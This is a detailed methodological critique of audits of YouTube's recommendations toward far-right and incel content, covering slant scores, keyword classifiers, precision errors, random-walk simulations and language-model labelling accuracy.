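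slant = (R − L)/(R + L).

The score runs from −1 to +1. A video with 27 right-wing landmarks and 3 left-wing ones scores (27 − 3)/30, or 0.8. The researchers called scores of 0.6 and above "very right" and scores below −0.6 "very left", with three bands in between. They scored a video only if it had more than 12 landmarks, since scores based on fewer are unstable. Even with 13, a single landmark can change the category, as a split of 10 to 3 gives 0.54 ("right") and a split of 11 to 2 gives 0.69 ("very right").

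The bigger limitation is that slant describes a video's audience. A Republican senator's speech on tax could score +1 if only conservatives shared it, while a white nationalist's video would score lower if many left-wing users shared it to condemn it. Haroon and colleagues trained their "very right" accounts on videos from known politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists, so the label doesn't mean extremist.

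Some studies have nevertheless defined extremity by slant. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told Markup journalist Angwin that her team based its threshold for a rabbit hole on the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ideological distribution. A tenth of any such distribution lies outside that range, however mild the videos are.

Haroon and colleagues avoid this confusion by measuring extremist content separately, using a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels compiled from earlier studies. But the list includes the categories Intellectual Dark Web, Religious Conservative and Socialist as well as White Identitarian and QAnon (a pro-Trump conspiracy theory), so a recommendation counted as "problematic" could be a Joe Rogan podcast.

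### Searching for telltale words

For their audit of incel videos, Papadamou and colleagues built a word list, starting with 395 terms from the Incels Wiki glossary. Three of the researchers independently marked the terms that expressed hate or misogyny or were directly tied to incel ideology. "Beta male" qualified, but everyday words such as "fuel" and "legit" did not. The team kept the 200 terms that at least two of the three had marked. Agreement among the three was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

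To decide how many terms a video must contain to count as incel-related, the first author watched 1,000 videos, chosen at random from those linked on incel-related forums, and labelled each "Incel-related" or "Other". The team then tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that best matched these labels. This rule flags a video if at least one term appears in the transcript and at least three appear in the comments.

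The researchers included comments because they wanted to trace the incel community as well as incel videos. They mention that incels comment heavily on some videos of women talking about feminism. Including comments is reasonable for tracing a community, but it means a flagged video may not be misogynistic. The rule flagged 4.4% of the videos linked on the possibly anti-incel r/IncelTears and 4.9% of those linked on r/Incels.

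Comments can be a very poor guide to whether a video itself is hateful. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra, 2022) studied Arabic videos about religion, using paid annotators to label the videos and software to label the comments. Among the harmless videos about Jews, atheists and Shia Muslims, more had mostly hateful comments than mostly harmless ones. The harmless videos about Jews had a higher proportion of hateful comments than the hateful videos about any other group.

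Word lists also miss people who avoid the listed words, such as an incel who uses only everyday language or a creator who only hints at their views. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that many in the Alt-lite are accused of "dog-whistling", or toning down their real beliefs to reach a wider public and avoid bans.

### What the incel audit's precision of 0.79 means

*Precision* is the share of flagged videos that belong to the category. *Recall* is the share of videos in the category that the rule flags. For the chosen rule, Papadamou and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.83, a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.79. Although the precision is 0.79, the figures taken together are inconsistent with 79% of the flagged videos being incel-related.

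The F1 score for a single category is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which would be 0.81 here. The rule would also have had to flag about 46% of the sample to produce these figures, but it flagged only 4.5% of the full set the sample came from (290 of 6,452 videos).

The team probably calculated each figure separately for "Incel-related" and "Other" videos, then averaged them, weighting each category by its size. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, as it does here. Because most videos are "Other", the average mainly shows how well the rule recognises those videos.

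The following counts are invented, but they reproduce all four published figures:

| | Really incel-related | Really other |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 147 | 808 |

Here only 22 of the 45 flags are correct, and the rule misses 147 of the 169 incel-related videos. Slightly different counts would also fit, but if the rule flagged about 45 videos in the sample, its precision for incel-related videos must have been near one half. Even that may overstate its precision, because the team chose the thresholds using the same 1,000 videos it used to test them.

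### Why rare content is a problem

The estimate of how often YouTube recommends incel videos to ordinary viewers depends on the control graph, which the team built from random Reddit links. The rule flagged 428 of the graph's 29,294 videos, or about 1.5%, as incel-related. The manual check covered only videos from the incel forums, so the share of those 428 that were flagged correctly is unknown.

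What matters there is the *false-positive rate*, the share of videos outside the category that the rule wrongly flags. When nearly every video is outside the category, even a tiny rate produces many false flags:

| False-positive rate | False flags in the control graph | Share of the 428 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 145 | about a third |
| 1% | about 290 | about two thirds |

At 1.5%, every flag could be false. The share of flagged videos that are incel-related could therefore be anything from nearly all to very few, which makes the audit's estimate of how often viewers encounter such videos uncertain too. The audit may also have missed many incel-related videos, which would lower its estimate.

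The forum sample can't establish the rule's precision in the control graph. In the invented table the false-positive rate is 23/831, or 2.8%. At that rate the control graph would contain about 800 false flags, nearly twice the 428 videos the rule flagged there in total. The true rate must therefore be lower there, as expected, since random videos attract fewer incel commenters. But incel videos are rarer there too, so precision could be better or worse than in the forum sample. Watching a random hundred of the flagged videos would have taken a few hours and provided an estimate.

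Albadi and colleagues trained their classifier, a program that sorts videos into hateful and harmless, on search results, then tested it again on 100 random recommended videos. It wrongly flagged only 4 of the 92 harmless videos, but it flagged 10 in total, so 40% of its flags were wrong. The sample is small, but it shows how a classifier that is right 94% of the time can still be a poor basis for counting hateful videos.

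### Asking a language model

Language models can read the transcript of every video in a large snapshot and don't depend on a fixed list of words. Their measured accuracy varies widely with the test. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label videos by topic and stance. The model identified topics such as vaccines and US politics correctly 95% to 98% of the time, and stance 90% to 100% of the time. But the researchers had collected the 350 test videos by hand, with searches such as "proof earth is flat", which tend to find clear cases. All the model's topic errors were false positives, which matter most when the content is rare.

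Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with YouTube videos in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. Two research assistants labelled 300 videos as conspiratorial or extreme, or as neither, and a third person settled disagreements. The assistants' agreement was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, a version of the same scale for two labellers. Against the final labels, the small model GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 62% and a recall of 88%. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged fewer videos, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 57%. Llama 3.3 was in between, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 69%.

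The study also reports GPT-4o-mini's precision as 74%, but this is an average over both categories, and the precision of the flags alone is again lower. We can calculate from the model's averaged recall of 73% that it wrongly flagged about 42% of the harmless videos. Most of YouTube is surely easier to judge than this test set, but the model handled the difficult cases badly.

The same researchers had a language model score videos on a scale from liberal to conservative, and its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Models can therefore measure slant much more reliably than extremity, which makes it tempting to use slant as a proxy for extremity.

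Coded language is hard for both models and people to judge. In *MuSeD* (2025), a dataset of Spanish-language videos for detecting sexism, a fifth of GPT-4o's errors involved implicit sexism, such as stereotypes. People also agreed less on those videos (0.61 and 0.70 on the study's two measures) than on the whole dataset (0.83 and 0.85). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, cites evidence that the same model may label an implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. It also reports that models have different political leanings when they label media bias.

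Human labels also vary with who assigns them. For *MetaHarm* (2025), domain experts, paid crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same 19,422 YouTube videos. The experts labelled 78% of them harmful, the crowdworkers 65% and the model 54%. All three labelled the same video harmful in only 26% of cases.

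## How often does following recommendations lead to far-right channels?

Researchers can use the labelled channels and weighted arrows to estimate how often a viewer who keeps following recommendations would come across an extremist channel. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that a viewer who starts from an Alt-lite channel and follows recommended channels has about a 4% chance of reaching one within five clicks. For a viewer who follows recommended videos instead, they report about 0.05%. Ledwich and Zaitsev, who published later the same year, concluded that YouTube steers people away from extremism, although the recommendations the two teams recorded differ less than their conclusions.

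### How the random walk works

Both of the first two figures come from a *random walk*, a simulated viewer who moves through the recommendation graph by picking each next recommendation by chance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran it like this:

1. Pick a starting channel from one group, such as the Alt-lite. The chance of picking a channel is proportional to its subscribers, so one with a million is ten times as likely to come up as one with 100,000.
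2. Follow one of the arrows leaving that channel, with a probability equal to the arrow's weight.
3. Repeat from the new channel until the walk has taken five steps or has nowhere to go.
4. Run 10,000 walks from each starting group, first in the channel graph and then in the video graph.

The main result is *reachability@k*, the share of walks that reached at least one channel in a given group within k steps. A walk counts even if it left the group at the next step, so reachability cannot fall as k rises. The researchers also recorded the share of walks that were at a channel in each group at step k exactly, which can fall.

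In the graph of four imaginary videos, a quarter of the walks that start from the television report (A) reach the white nationalist's lecture (D) on their third step. Others first reach it on the fifth, which brings reachability@5 to 7/16, or about 44%. But only 25% of walks are at D on step five, because most of those that had reached it on step three are elsewhere by then.

The videos a simulated viewer has already visited don't affect its recommendations, so at step five it gets the same ones as someone who has just opened that page from a search engine. The walk therefore can't reproduce Zeynep Tufekci's experience, described in the *New York Times*, of YouTube seeming to respond to what she had already watched.

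### What the walks found

In the channel graph, about 4% of walks from the Alt-lite and 1.5% of walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-right channel within five steps. Moves between these two milder groups were much more common, with about 10% of walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reaching an Alt-lite channel in one step and 25% within five. From the media channels, 2.5% of walks reached the Intellectual Dark Web and slightly less than 1% reached the Alt-lite. The graph had no direct links to the Alt-right from the media channels or the Intellectual Dark Web, so walks from those groups could reach it only through the Alt-lite.

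Because the 4% result represents 400 of 10,000 simulated walks, chance in the simulation could shift it by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The snapshot of recommendations adds much more uncertainty. The crawlers collected 14,283 channel recommendations for 349 channels, or about 41 each, so a single appearance by an Alt-right channel on a typical page would add more than two percentage points to the weight of an arrow in the graph. The team's method of finding channels probably also makes the graph look better connected than it was.

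The 4% figure is also based on recommendations that many viewers may never have used. They appeared on channel pages, which viewers don't need to open to go from one video to the next.

The video graph is closer to how people use the site. About 7% of walks starting from the Intellectual Dark Web reached an Alt-lite channel. Of the walks starting from the media channels, 4.5% reached the Intellectual Dark Web and 1.5% reached the Alt-lite, both higher than in the channel graph. But only about 0.05% of walks starting from the Alt-lite reached the Alt-right. The researchers concluded that viewers could find Alt-right content through recommended channels but not through recommended videos.

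### The recommendations nobody labelled

Both sets of results depend on how the walks handle "Other", the node for all unlabelled destinations. Walks in the channel graph stopped when they reached it, while walks in the video graph could not enter it. In the channel graph, "Other" received about 25% of the weight leaving Alt-lite channels and 62% of the weight leaving media channels. Stopping there probably understates somewhat how reachable extremist channels are, because a real viewer could come back from an unlabelled channel, and some unlabelled channels may have been extremist themselves.

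The same rule would have been useless in the video graph, where over 75% of the weight went to "Other" and fewer than one walk in a thousand from the Alt-lite would have lasted five steps. In the version of the paper published in 2020, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the average share of recommendations that ran from each group to each other group, so we can work out what the ban on entering "Other" does to a walk that has reached the Alt-lite:

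| Destination | Share of video recommendations | Share once "Other" is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite | 12.70% | 68.5% |
| Media | 3.24% | 17.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | 2.46% | 13.3% |
| Alt-right | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| Other | 81.47% | none |

The last column shows each share divided by 18.53%, the total that went to labelled channels. For the Alt-right, 0.13/18.53 is about 0.7%, so the ban makes a step there more than five times as likely.

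The effect grows over several steps. If every channel recommended other groups at its own group's average rates, and walks from the Alt-lite stopped at "Other", about 0.15% of them would reach the Alt-right within five steps. If the walks could not enter "Other", about 2% would, which is 13 times as many even though the recommendations are identical.

### Why is the reported figure so low?

Neither estimate matches the 0.05% that the paper reports for five steps. If the average chance of stepping from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right is 0.7%, the chance of having reached the Alt-right should be at least 0.7% after one step and can only rise with more steps. The paper's five-step figure is one-fourteenth of that.

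Random variation in the simulation can't explain this gap. With a 0.7% chance, about 70 of the 10,000 walks would reach the Alt-right on the first step, but the paper's figure implies about five after all the steps.

The use of averages doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy either. The simulation rescales each channel's arrows separately, scaling them up far more for a channel that sent nearly all its recommendations to "Other" than for one that sent few there, but rescaling never reduces an arrow's weight. If every Alt-lite channel were equally likely to be the starting point, and the paper's averages also count every channel equally, at least 0.13% of walks would reach the Alt-right on the first step, which is still more than 0.05%.

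The walks usually started from popular channels, though, which probably explains much of the gap. If popular Alt-lite channels had fewer links to the Alt-right than obscure ones, the walks would reach the Alt-right less often. There is good evidence of a similar pattern among media channels. On average, 4.4% of their channel recommendations went to the Alt-lite, yet slightly less than 1% of walks from media channels reached the Alt-lite within five steps. The media channels with the most subscribers must have linked to it much less than the others did.

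We can see how unusual the 0.05% is by repeating the calculation for other routes, again giving every channel the average arrows of its group:

| Graph | From | To | Averages imply | Paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Alt-lite | Alt-right | 8% | 4% |
| Channel | Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-right | 3% | 1.5% |
| Channel | Media | Alt-lite | 9% | just under 1% |
| Video | Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 23% | 7% |
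| Video | Media | Alt-lite | 4% | 1.5% |
| Video | Alt-lite | Alt-right | 2% | 0.05% |

The reported figure is always lower, usually by a factor of two or three, once by about ten, and for the last route by 40. A factor of 40 could arise if nearly all the video recommendations from the Alt-lite to the Alt-right appeared on a few channels with small audiences. It could also be a mistake, since the paper contains others. The Alt-right's share of the Alt-lite's channel recommendations is 3.08% in the text but 3.38% in the table, and the table's shares for channel recommendations from the Alt-right add up to 117%. Neither mistake affects the calculations above. Rerunning the walk with the weights for individual channels could show which explanation is right.

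Until then, the 0.05% is weak evidence that recommended videos almost never led to the Alt-right. The raw share is more reliable. In mid-2019, for a browser with no account, about one in 770 video recommendations on Alt-lite channels led to an Alt-right channel on the list.

### The case that YouTube favours the mainstream

Ledwich and Zaitsev did not simulate viewers. They ran a scraper every day to record the recommendations beside videos from their 816 political channels, again without an account, and estimated how many times people had seen each recommendation. They call these showings *impressions*:

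impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B / all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The 10 is the number of top recommendations counted beside each video. If a video has 1,000 views and 5% of its recorded recommendations lead to a certain channel, the estimate is 0.05 × 1,000 × 10, or 500 impressions. A recommendation beside a popular video therefore counts for much more than one beside an obscure video, which suits a measure of what YouTube's audience as a whole is shown.

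They used these estimates to test four claims and found partial support for only one, that recommendations keep viewers of radical content in a bubble. Recommendations tended to stay within a category, but more so for mainstream channels than for fringe ones. Of the recommendations from centre-left mainstream channels, 51% went to channels in the same category, 18.2% to the "Partisan Left" and 11% to the "Partisan Right", two categories that consist mainly of large media outlets. Very few recommendations from White Identitarian or Conspiracy channels went to channels in the same category.

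Ledwich and Zaitsev rejected the other three claims: that YouTube favours right-wing content, that it exposes people to more extreme content than they would otherwise see, and that it leads viewers of mainstream channels to the extreme right. White Identitarian and Conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations from other kinds of channels. Conspiracy channels sent 5.5 million more impressions to the Partisan Right than they received from it, and Fox News gained the most of any right-wing channel. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

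The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because most of the comparisons are between flows in opposite directions. The net flow can be towards the mainstream even when a lot of traffic goes the other way. If extremist channels sent out 3 million impressions and received 1 million, the net flow would favour the mainstream by 2 million, but YouTube would still have shown extremist videos a million times.

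The word "actively" is also hard to justify. Recommendations disadvantaged socialist and social justice channels too, as well as independent creators in general. A system that favored big, popular channels would produce this pattern without responding to extremism. Supporting the third claim also requires an estimate of what people would have watched otherwise, which counts of recommendations can't provide.

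*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's result as suggesting a decline in rabbit holes, but they published no earlier measurement to compare it with.

Both teams' data show that video recommendations favoured mainstream channels over the far right. In the far-right audit, Alt-lite channels sent 3.24% of their video recommendations to media channels but received only 0.08% of the media channels' recommendations. Alt-right channels received 0.03% of the recommendations from Intellectual Dark Web channels and none from media channels. The audit left out some of the biggest media channels, so it probably understated how strongly recommendations favoured the mainstream.

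The main evidence for a path to the Alt-right came from recommended channels, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not analyse. The balance was different in channel recommendations, where media channels sent 4.36% of theirs to the Alt-lite and the Alt-lite sent 2.82% of its own to media channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev counted impressions across political YouTube, where mainstream channels have most of the views, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked what happens to someone already watching the Alt-lite.

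### The dispute over watch history

Most of the reaction to *Algorithmic Extremism* concerned its use of generic recommendations. According to Quartz, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the study's design rested on a flawed premise, because the danger lies in recommendations that adapt to a person. Tufekci mocked the idea of studying recommendation algorithms without logging in.

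Ledwich and Zaitsev had anticipated the objection in their paper. They did not expect a drastic difference between anonymous and logged-in viewers, because they thought it would be odd for YouTube to build such a complex system and then apply very different criteria to the two groups. They added that recommendations on a personal account seemed to follow the same pattern. After publication, they cited "real-world feedback", namely complaints from conspiracy theorists that YouTube was sending their viewers to Fox News.

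The argument about criteria doesn't work, because YouTube can apply the same formula to everybody and still recommend very different videos when viewing history is one of the inputs. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann points out that the Google paper cited in the study's defence describes personalised recommendations. He still considers the data valuable and offers a rewritten abstract that limits each finding to people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history, which seems about right.

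Ledwich had a better reply in an interview quoted in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020). He said that much of the research cited in support of radicalisation also used anonymous data, partly because personalised data is hard to get. He was correct; the far-right audit, for example, used anonymous data. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, a later study that accounted for personalisation, lists this limitation for both papers.

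The trade news site Tubefilter went further in *This Is Why Researchers Studying Radicalization On YouTube Need To Be Logged In* (2020), calling both studies "fatally flawed" as evidence about recommendations. It also reported that Manoel Horta Ribeiro, asked about this at a conference, agreed that it was very hard to claim that YouTube or its recommender was responsible for radicalisation. He thought there was solid evidence that people had moved to more radical content, but this evidence came from comments, not from the walks.

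Tubefilter's verdict is too harsh, because some real viewers are new or watch without signing in. YouTube also says that the current video is the main signal for what to play next, so the recommendations shown to an anonymous browser should be some guide to what other people see. But we can't infer from them whether a viewing history would lead to more Alt-right recommendations or fewer. A person who has watched ten Alt-lite videos might get more than the anonymous browser did, while one who mostly watches football might get fewer.

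### Earlier maps of the far right

Several earlier studies found that extremist channels were close to each other in the graph. The most ambitious was *Down the (White) Rabbit Hole* (2015), by O'Callaghan, Green and colleagues. They collected links to YouTube from the tweets of extreme-right accounts between June 2012 and May 2013, which gave them 26,460 seed channels for the English-language data and 3,046 for the German-language data. They used the titles, descriptions and keywords of the channels' videos to sort the channels into categories of extreme-right content, then looked at which channels YouTube suggested beside them.

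They found that someone who opened an extreme-right video was very likely to be offered more videos from the same category or a related one, and unlikely to be offered anything else. They call immersion in an ideological bubble "an almost certain outcome". In a summary for VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, they describe a case where the suggested videos all appeared to be about white supremacism. One, from David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, had more than 300,000 views.

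This is evidence for a filter bubble but not for a rabbit hole. Some clustering is normal on YouTube. O'Callaghan and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that, across videos of all kinds, a related video had a 25% chance of being in the same category as the original. The rate for the extreme right seems to have been well above that, but the proper comparison would be with other narrow interests, such as model railways, rather than with YouTube's broad categories.

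Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2018), in *How YouTube helps to unite the Right*, mapped 13,529 channels and reported preliminary results that YouTube's recommendations were helping to form a far-right filter bubble. Maps like this reveal clusters, which are groups of channels with many recommendations among themselves and few to other channels. A cluster shows which channels YouTube treats as similar, but not how often viewers enter it. A tight cluster could even be hard to enter, if few recommendations lead there from outside. Ledwich and Zaitsev drew a similar map a year later but found small White Identitarian channels scattered across it. The two maps used different channels and labels, so it's hard to say whether YouTube had changed.

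In *Counter-messages as Prevention or Promotion of Extremism?!*, Schmitt, Rieger and colleagues (2018) started from harmless but unusual videos, those of two campaigns against extremism, and mapped the videos that YouTube related to them. One campaign, from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, had eight videos in which popular YouTubers explained terms such as "caliphate" and "jihad". The other, ExitUSA, had four videos meant to help people leave white supremacist groups. Extremist videos were close to both campaigns' videos in the network, and some were directly connected to them, so a viewer could be one click from extremist propaganda.

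The likely cause is that both kinds of video use the same words. A recommender that matches topics will put a video about leaving a white supremacist group near videos by such groups, even if nobody finds the extremist ones more engaging. That is a problem for the people who run these campaigns, but 12 videos about extremism can't show how close extremist content is to cooking or news videos. Schmitt and colleagues also defined extremist messages broadly, including conspiracy theories, hate speech and propaganda, without requiring any call for violence.

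### What the count of studies shows

By the end of 2020 there were enough studies for a systematic review. Yesilada and Lewandowsky screened 1,187 and kept 23. Of these, 14 implicated YouTube's recommender in leading people to "problematic" content, seven had mixed results, and two, including Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper, did not implicate it. The review puts the far-right audit among the seven with mixed results.

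The 14-to-two split is weak evidence about far-right channels because only seven of the studies were about extremist content and two about radicalising content. The others covered subjects such as vaccines, pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and videos unsuitable for children. One of these used a crawler and found that viewers could get to conspiracy theories from videos about martial arts and tiny houses.

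Under the review's definition, either of two findings also counts against the recommender. One is that recommendations lead from harmless channels to problematic ones, and the accusation that YouTube radicalises ordinary viewers depends on this finding. The other is that the recommender suggests more problematic content to people who already watch some. According to Yesilada and Lewandowsky, the studies of extremist content mostly looked at this second effect, called a filter bubble.

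The count also doesn't allow for how good each study was. The designs were too different for the reviewers to combine the numbers, so they summarised the studies in words and assumed that all were of equal quality. A map that starts from a dozen videos counts as much as one that covers hundreds of thousands. Most of the 23 studies also ignored viewers' histories, the weakness that critics found in Ledwich and Zaitsev's paper, so the 14 can't be treated as independent confirmations.

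### Chance clicks and real clicks

A simulated walk through YouTube's recommendations measures which channels users could reach by clicking. If no path leads from the news to the Alt-right, recommendations can't take anyone there, so finding that walks rarely reach Alt-right channels on a complete graph would be strong evidence against the claim that recommendations lead people to them. Walks that often reached those channels would show only that users could get there.

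Real viewers don't click at random, and in the four-video graph their choices strongly affect where they end up, even though the recommendations are the same for everyone. A viewer who always picks the most extreme suggestion gets from the television report to the white nationalist's lecture every time, while one who always picks the mildest never does. If half of the remaining viewers closed the app before each click, the share of random walks that reach the lecture in three clicks would fall from one in four to one in 32.

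The walk also does not account for where a recommendation appears on the page, so a channel at the bottom of the list counts as much as one at the top. Position affects clicks, so if Alt-right channels tended to appear near the bottom, the walk overstates how often people would have followed recommendations to them.

The 4% is hard to translate into a number of people, mainly because it applies to a simulated viewer who is already on an Alt-lite channel, and most of YouTube's audience never is. The researchers argue that even low percentages could mean a significant number of views because these channels are so popular, and they may be right. But multiplying a channel's views by 4% doesn't give that number. Steven Crowder's channel, the most popular in the Alt-lite, had 727 million views, and 4% of that is 29 million. Its viewers would have gone on to an Alt-right channel 29 million times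 only if every view had been followed by a random walk through the lists of recommended channels.

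## How often does YouTube recommend misogynistic videos?

Estimates of how often YouTube recommends misogynistic videos range from about one recommendation in 70 to more than one in three, mostly because the simulated viewers behaved differently. The low estimate comes from the incel audit by Papadamou and colleagues, which used random walks like those in the far-right audit. The high estimate comes from researchers who posed as teenage boys on YouTube Shorts, searched for figures such as Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny, and liked every such video that appeared.

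### What YouTube recommended beside incel videos

Papadamou and colleagues built two graphs of YouTube recommendations, one starting from 6,452 videos shared on incel-related Reddit forums and a control starting from 5,793 random Reddit videos. With the recommended videos added, the forum graph had 37,747 videos and the control graph had 29,294. The researchers used a word list to identify incel-related videos, a method that can also flag harmless videos that incels have commented on. It flagged 2.9% of the videos in the forum graph and 1.5% of those in the control graph.

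The paper also gives the number of links between flagged videos and the rest, from which we can work out how often each kind of video led to an incel-related one:

| Links from | Forum graph | Control graph |
|---|---|---|
| Incel-related videos | 889 of 4,521 (20%) | 89 of 862 (10%) |
| Other videos | 3,160 of 107,866 (2.9%) | 842 of 55,629 (1.5%) |

Papadamou and colleagues point out that incel-related videos were recommended more often from other videos than from each other, and suggest that YouTube's software may be unable to recognise them. But the other videos had far more links of every kind. In both graphs, an incel-related video was about seven times as likely as one of the other videos to lead to an incel-related one. The software evidently did connect incel-related videos, perhaps because they shared a subject or an audience.

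The team then ran 1,000 five-step random walks from each kind of video in each graph. Of the walks that started from an unrelated video, 10.8% reached at least one incel-related video in the forum graph and 6.3% did in the control graph. For walks that started from an incel-related video, the figures were 43.4% and 36.5%.

The paper's headline figure of 6.3% is roughly what we would expect if incel-related videos were scattered at random. A viewer with a 1.5% chance of meeting one at each step has a 1 − 0.985^5, or 7.3%, chance of meeting at least one in five steps. The paper presents the figure as a sign that YouTube may steer people towards incel content, but steering would mean that the chance grew as the walk went on, and the paper reports no such growth for these walks. Papadamou and colleagues conclude that a casual viewer without a watch history is unlikely to end up in a region dominated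 by incel-related videos.

Comparing the starting videos with the ones YouTube recommended also gives little sign that it steers viewers toward incel content. Among the forum videos, the rule flagged 4.5% of the starting videos but only about 2.5% of the recommended ones, so recommendations lowered the overall share of incel content. Among the control videos, it flagged 1.1% of the starting videos and about 1.5% of the recommended ones. That small difference could come from the labelling rule, because recommended videos are probably more popular than random ones, and a video with more comments has more chances to contain three incel terms.

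The paper's evidence that the incel community was growing on YouTube is also hard to interpret. Monthly commenters on the forum videos rose from 30,000 in February 2017 to 132,000 in April 2019, while those on the control videos rose from 18,000 to 53,000. But the rule flagged fewer than one in 20 of the forum videos, so most of these people were commenting on videos it did not flag.

### Does YouTube recommend more to people who keep watching?

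Papadamou and colleagues claim that YouTube recommends incel-related videos more and more often to people who keep choosing them. They examined walks that started from an incel-related video and had so far contained only incel-related videos. They report that in the forum graph, the chance that the next video would also be incel-related rose from 4.1% after one such video to 9.4% after two, 11.4% after three, 18.9% after four and 30.1% after five. In the control graph, it rose from 2.1% to 17.7%.

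YouTube's software cannot have caused this rise by responding to a viewer, because the walks involved no viewer. As in the far-right audit, they moved through a fixed graph, so each video had the same recommendations whether a walk reached it after one incel-related video or five.

A fixed graph can still produce a rise if incel-related videos are more tightly linked in some regions than in others. For example, 1,000 walks might start from incel-related videos, half in a region where 60% of links lead to another incel-related video and half in a region where only 10% do, with no walk able to cross between the regions.

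| Incel-related videos in a row | Walks left in the dense region | Walks left in the sparse region | Chance that the next is incel-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 35% |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 53% |
| 3 | 180 | 5 | 59% |

The chance rises from 35% to 59% even though the links don't change. Walks in the sparse region soon reach a different kind of video and are excluded from the calculation, so a walk with a longer unbroken run is more likely to have been in the dense region from the start.

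The real graph did have dense regions. In the forum graph, 10% of the incel-related videos had more than half of their recommendations going to other incel-related videos. Someone who found one of these could easily have kept going. It would hardly have mattered to them whether the software was adapting to what they watched or they had reached a cluster of similar videos, but the difference matters for the accusation against YouTube. A cluster shows only that YouTube groups similar videos together, as it presumably also does for chess and fishing. We can't tell from the audit whether a watch history would have made the recommendations worse.

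### The first step doesn't add up

These percentages have a more basic problem. About 20% of the links from incel-related videos in the forum graph led to other incel-related videos, so roughly 200 of the 1,000 walks should have reached one on the first step, but the reported 4.1% implies only 41.

The two figures needn't match exactly, because a walk starts from a random video and some videos have more links than others. But another of the paper's results shows that the chance can't be as low as 4.1%. Of the incel-related videos, 4.6% had more than 80% of their recommendations going to incel-related videos, and a further 5.4% had between 50% and 80%. Walks from these videos alone would bring the chance to at least 0.046 × 0.8 + 0.054 × 0.5, or about 6.4%. The control graph has the same problem, since the paper reports 2.1% but the minimum is 4.3%.

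The later percentages are impossible if the earlier ones are right. If 41 of 1,000 walks reached a second incel-related video and 9.4% of those reached a third, only about four walks would remain, and probably none after the next step. Those counts are too small to produce 18.9% or 30.1%.

The table's second column gives the chance of meeting at least one more incel-related video in the "next 5-M hops", where M is the number already watched in a row. When M is 5, no hops are left, yet the table gives a chance of 47.9%. Papadamou's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, includes the same audit and describes the table in the same words.

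The most likely explanation is that the columns measure something other than what the caption describes. The paper's conclusion describes the 9.4% as the share of a viewer's recommendations that are incel-related, which differs from the caption's description. The counts of links are better evidence because they are simpler and consistent with each other. They support the claim that incel-related videos often led to other incel-related videos, but not that YouTube adjusted its recommendations for people who watched them.

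### Reset Australia's ten accounts

An account with a watch history can show how YouTube responds to a viewer, which a fixed graph can't. In 2022 Elise Thomas and Kata Balint tested YouTube with ten accounts, half posing as young Australian men and half as boys under 18. They had support from Reset Australia, a charity that researches online harms. *Unprompted and unwarranted* (Thomas, 2022) describes how they used eight of the accounts to watch, like and subscribe to right-wing channels, ranging from mainstream television shows to neo-Nazi groups. With the other two, they watched and engaged only with what YouTube recommended.

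The researchers set out to test whether YouTube would push the more moderate accounts towards the far right, and found that it didn't. Accounts continued to get the kind of videos they had started with, whether mainstream right-wing or extreme. But YouTube recommended misogynistic, anti-trans and manosphere videos to all ten accounts. For most of them, these recommendations began with clips of Jordan Peterson or the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, such as "When Entitled Women Get Humbled". The list of things the accounts had followed did not include Peterson's name or his channel.

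The result was "unprompted", as Thomas calls it, in the sense that nobody had searched for misogyny. But eight of the ten accounts had a right-wing history, and people who watch right-wing commentary probably also watch a lot of Peterson, so a recommender that learns which videos the same people watch would suggest his. Only the two unseeded accounts resembled an ordinary boy's, and even on those the analysts were engaging with the videos YouTube suggested.

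Thomas doesn't report how long it took for the first misogynistic video to appear or what share of recommendations were misogynistic, and says that the study was small and short. The summary of the full report, *Algorithms as a weapon against women*, describes the study as qualitative. The study is good evidence that YouTube could recommend these videos to accounts that hadn't asked for them, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

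### Dublin City University's ten phones

*Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024) adapted the Australian design for short videos and counted the results. It used ten blank smartphones, five for YouTube Shorts and five for TikTok. On each app, two accounts with ordinary interests posed as a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old, and two more of the same ages posed as "manosphere-curious". The fifth was a blank control account that didn't seek out or engage with anything.

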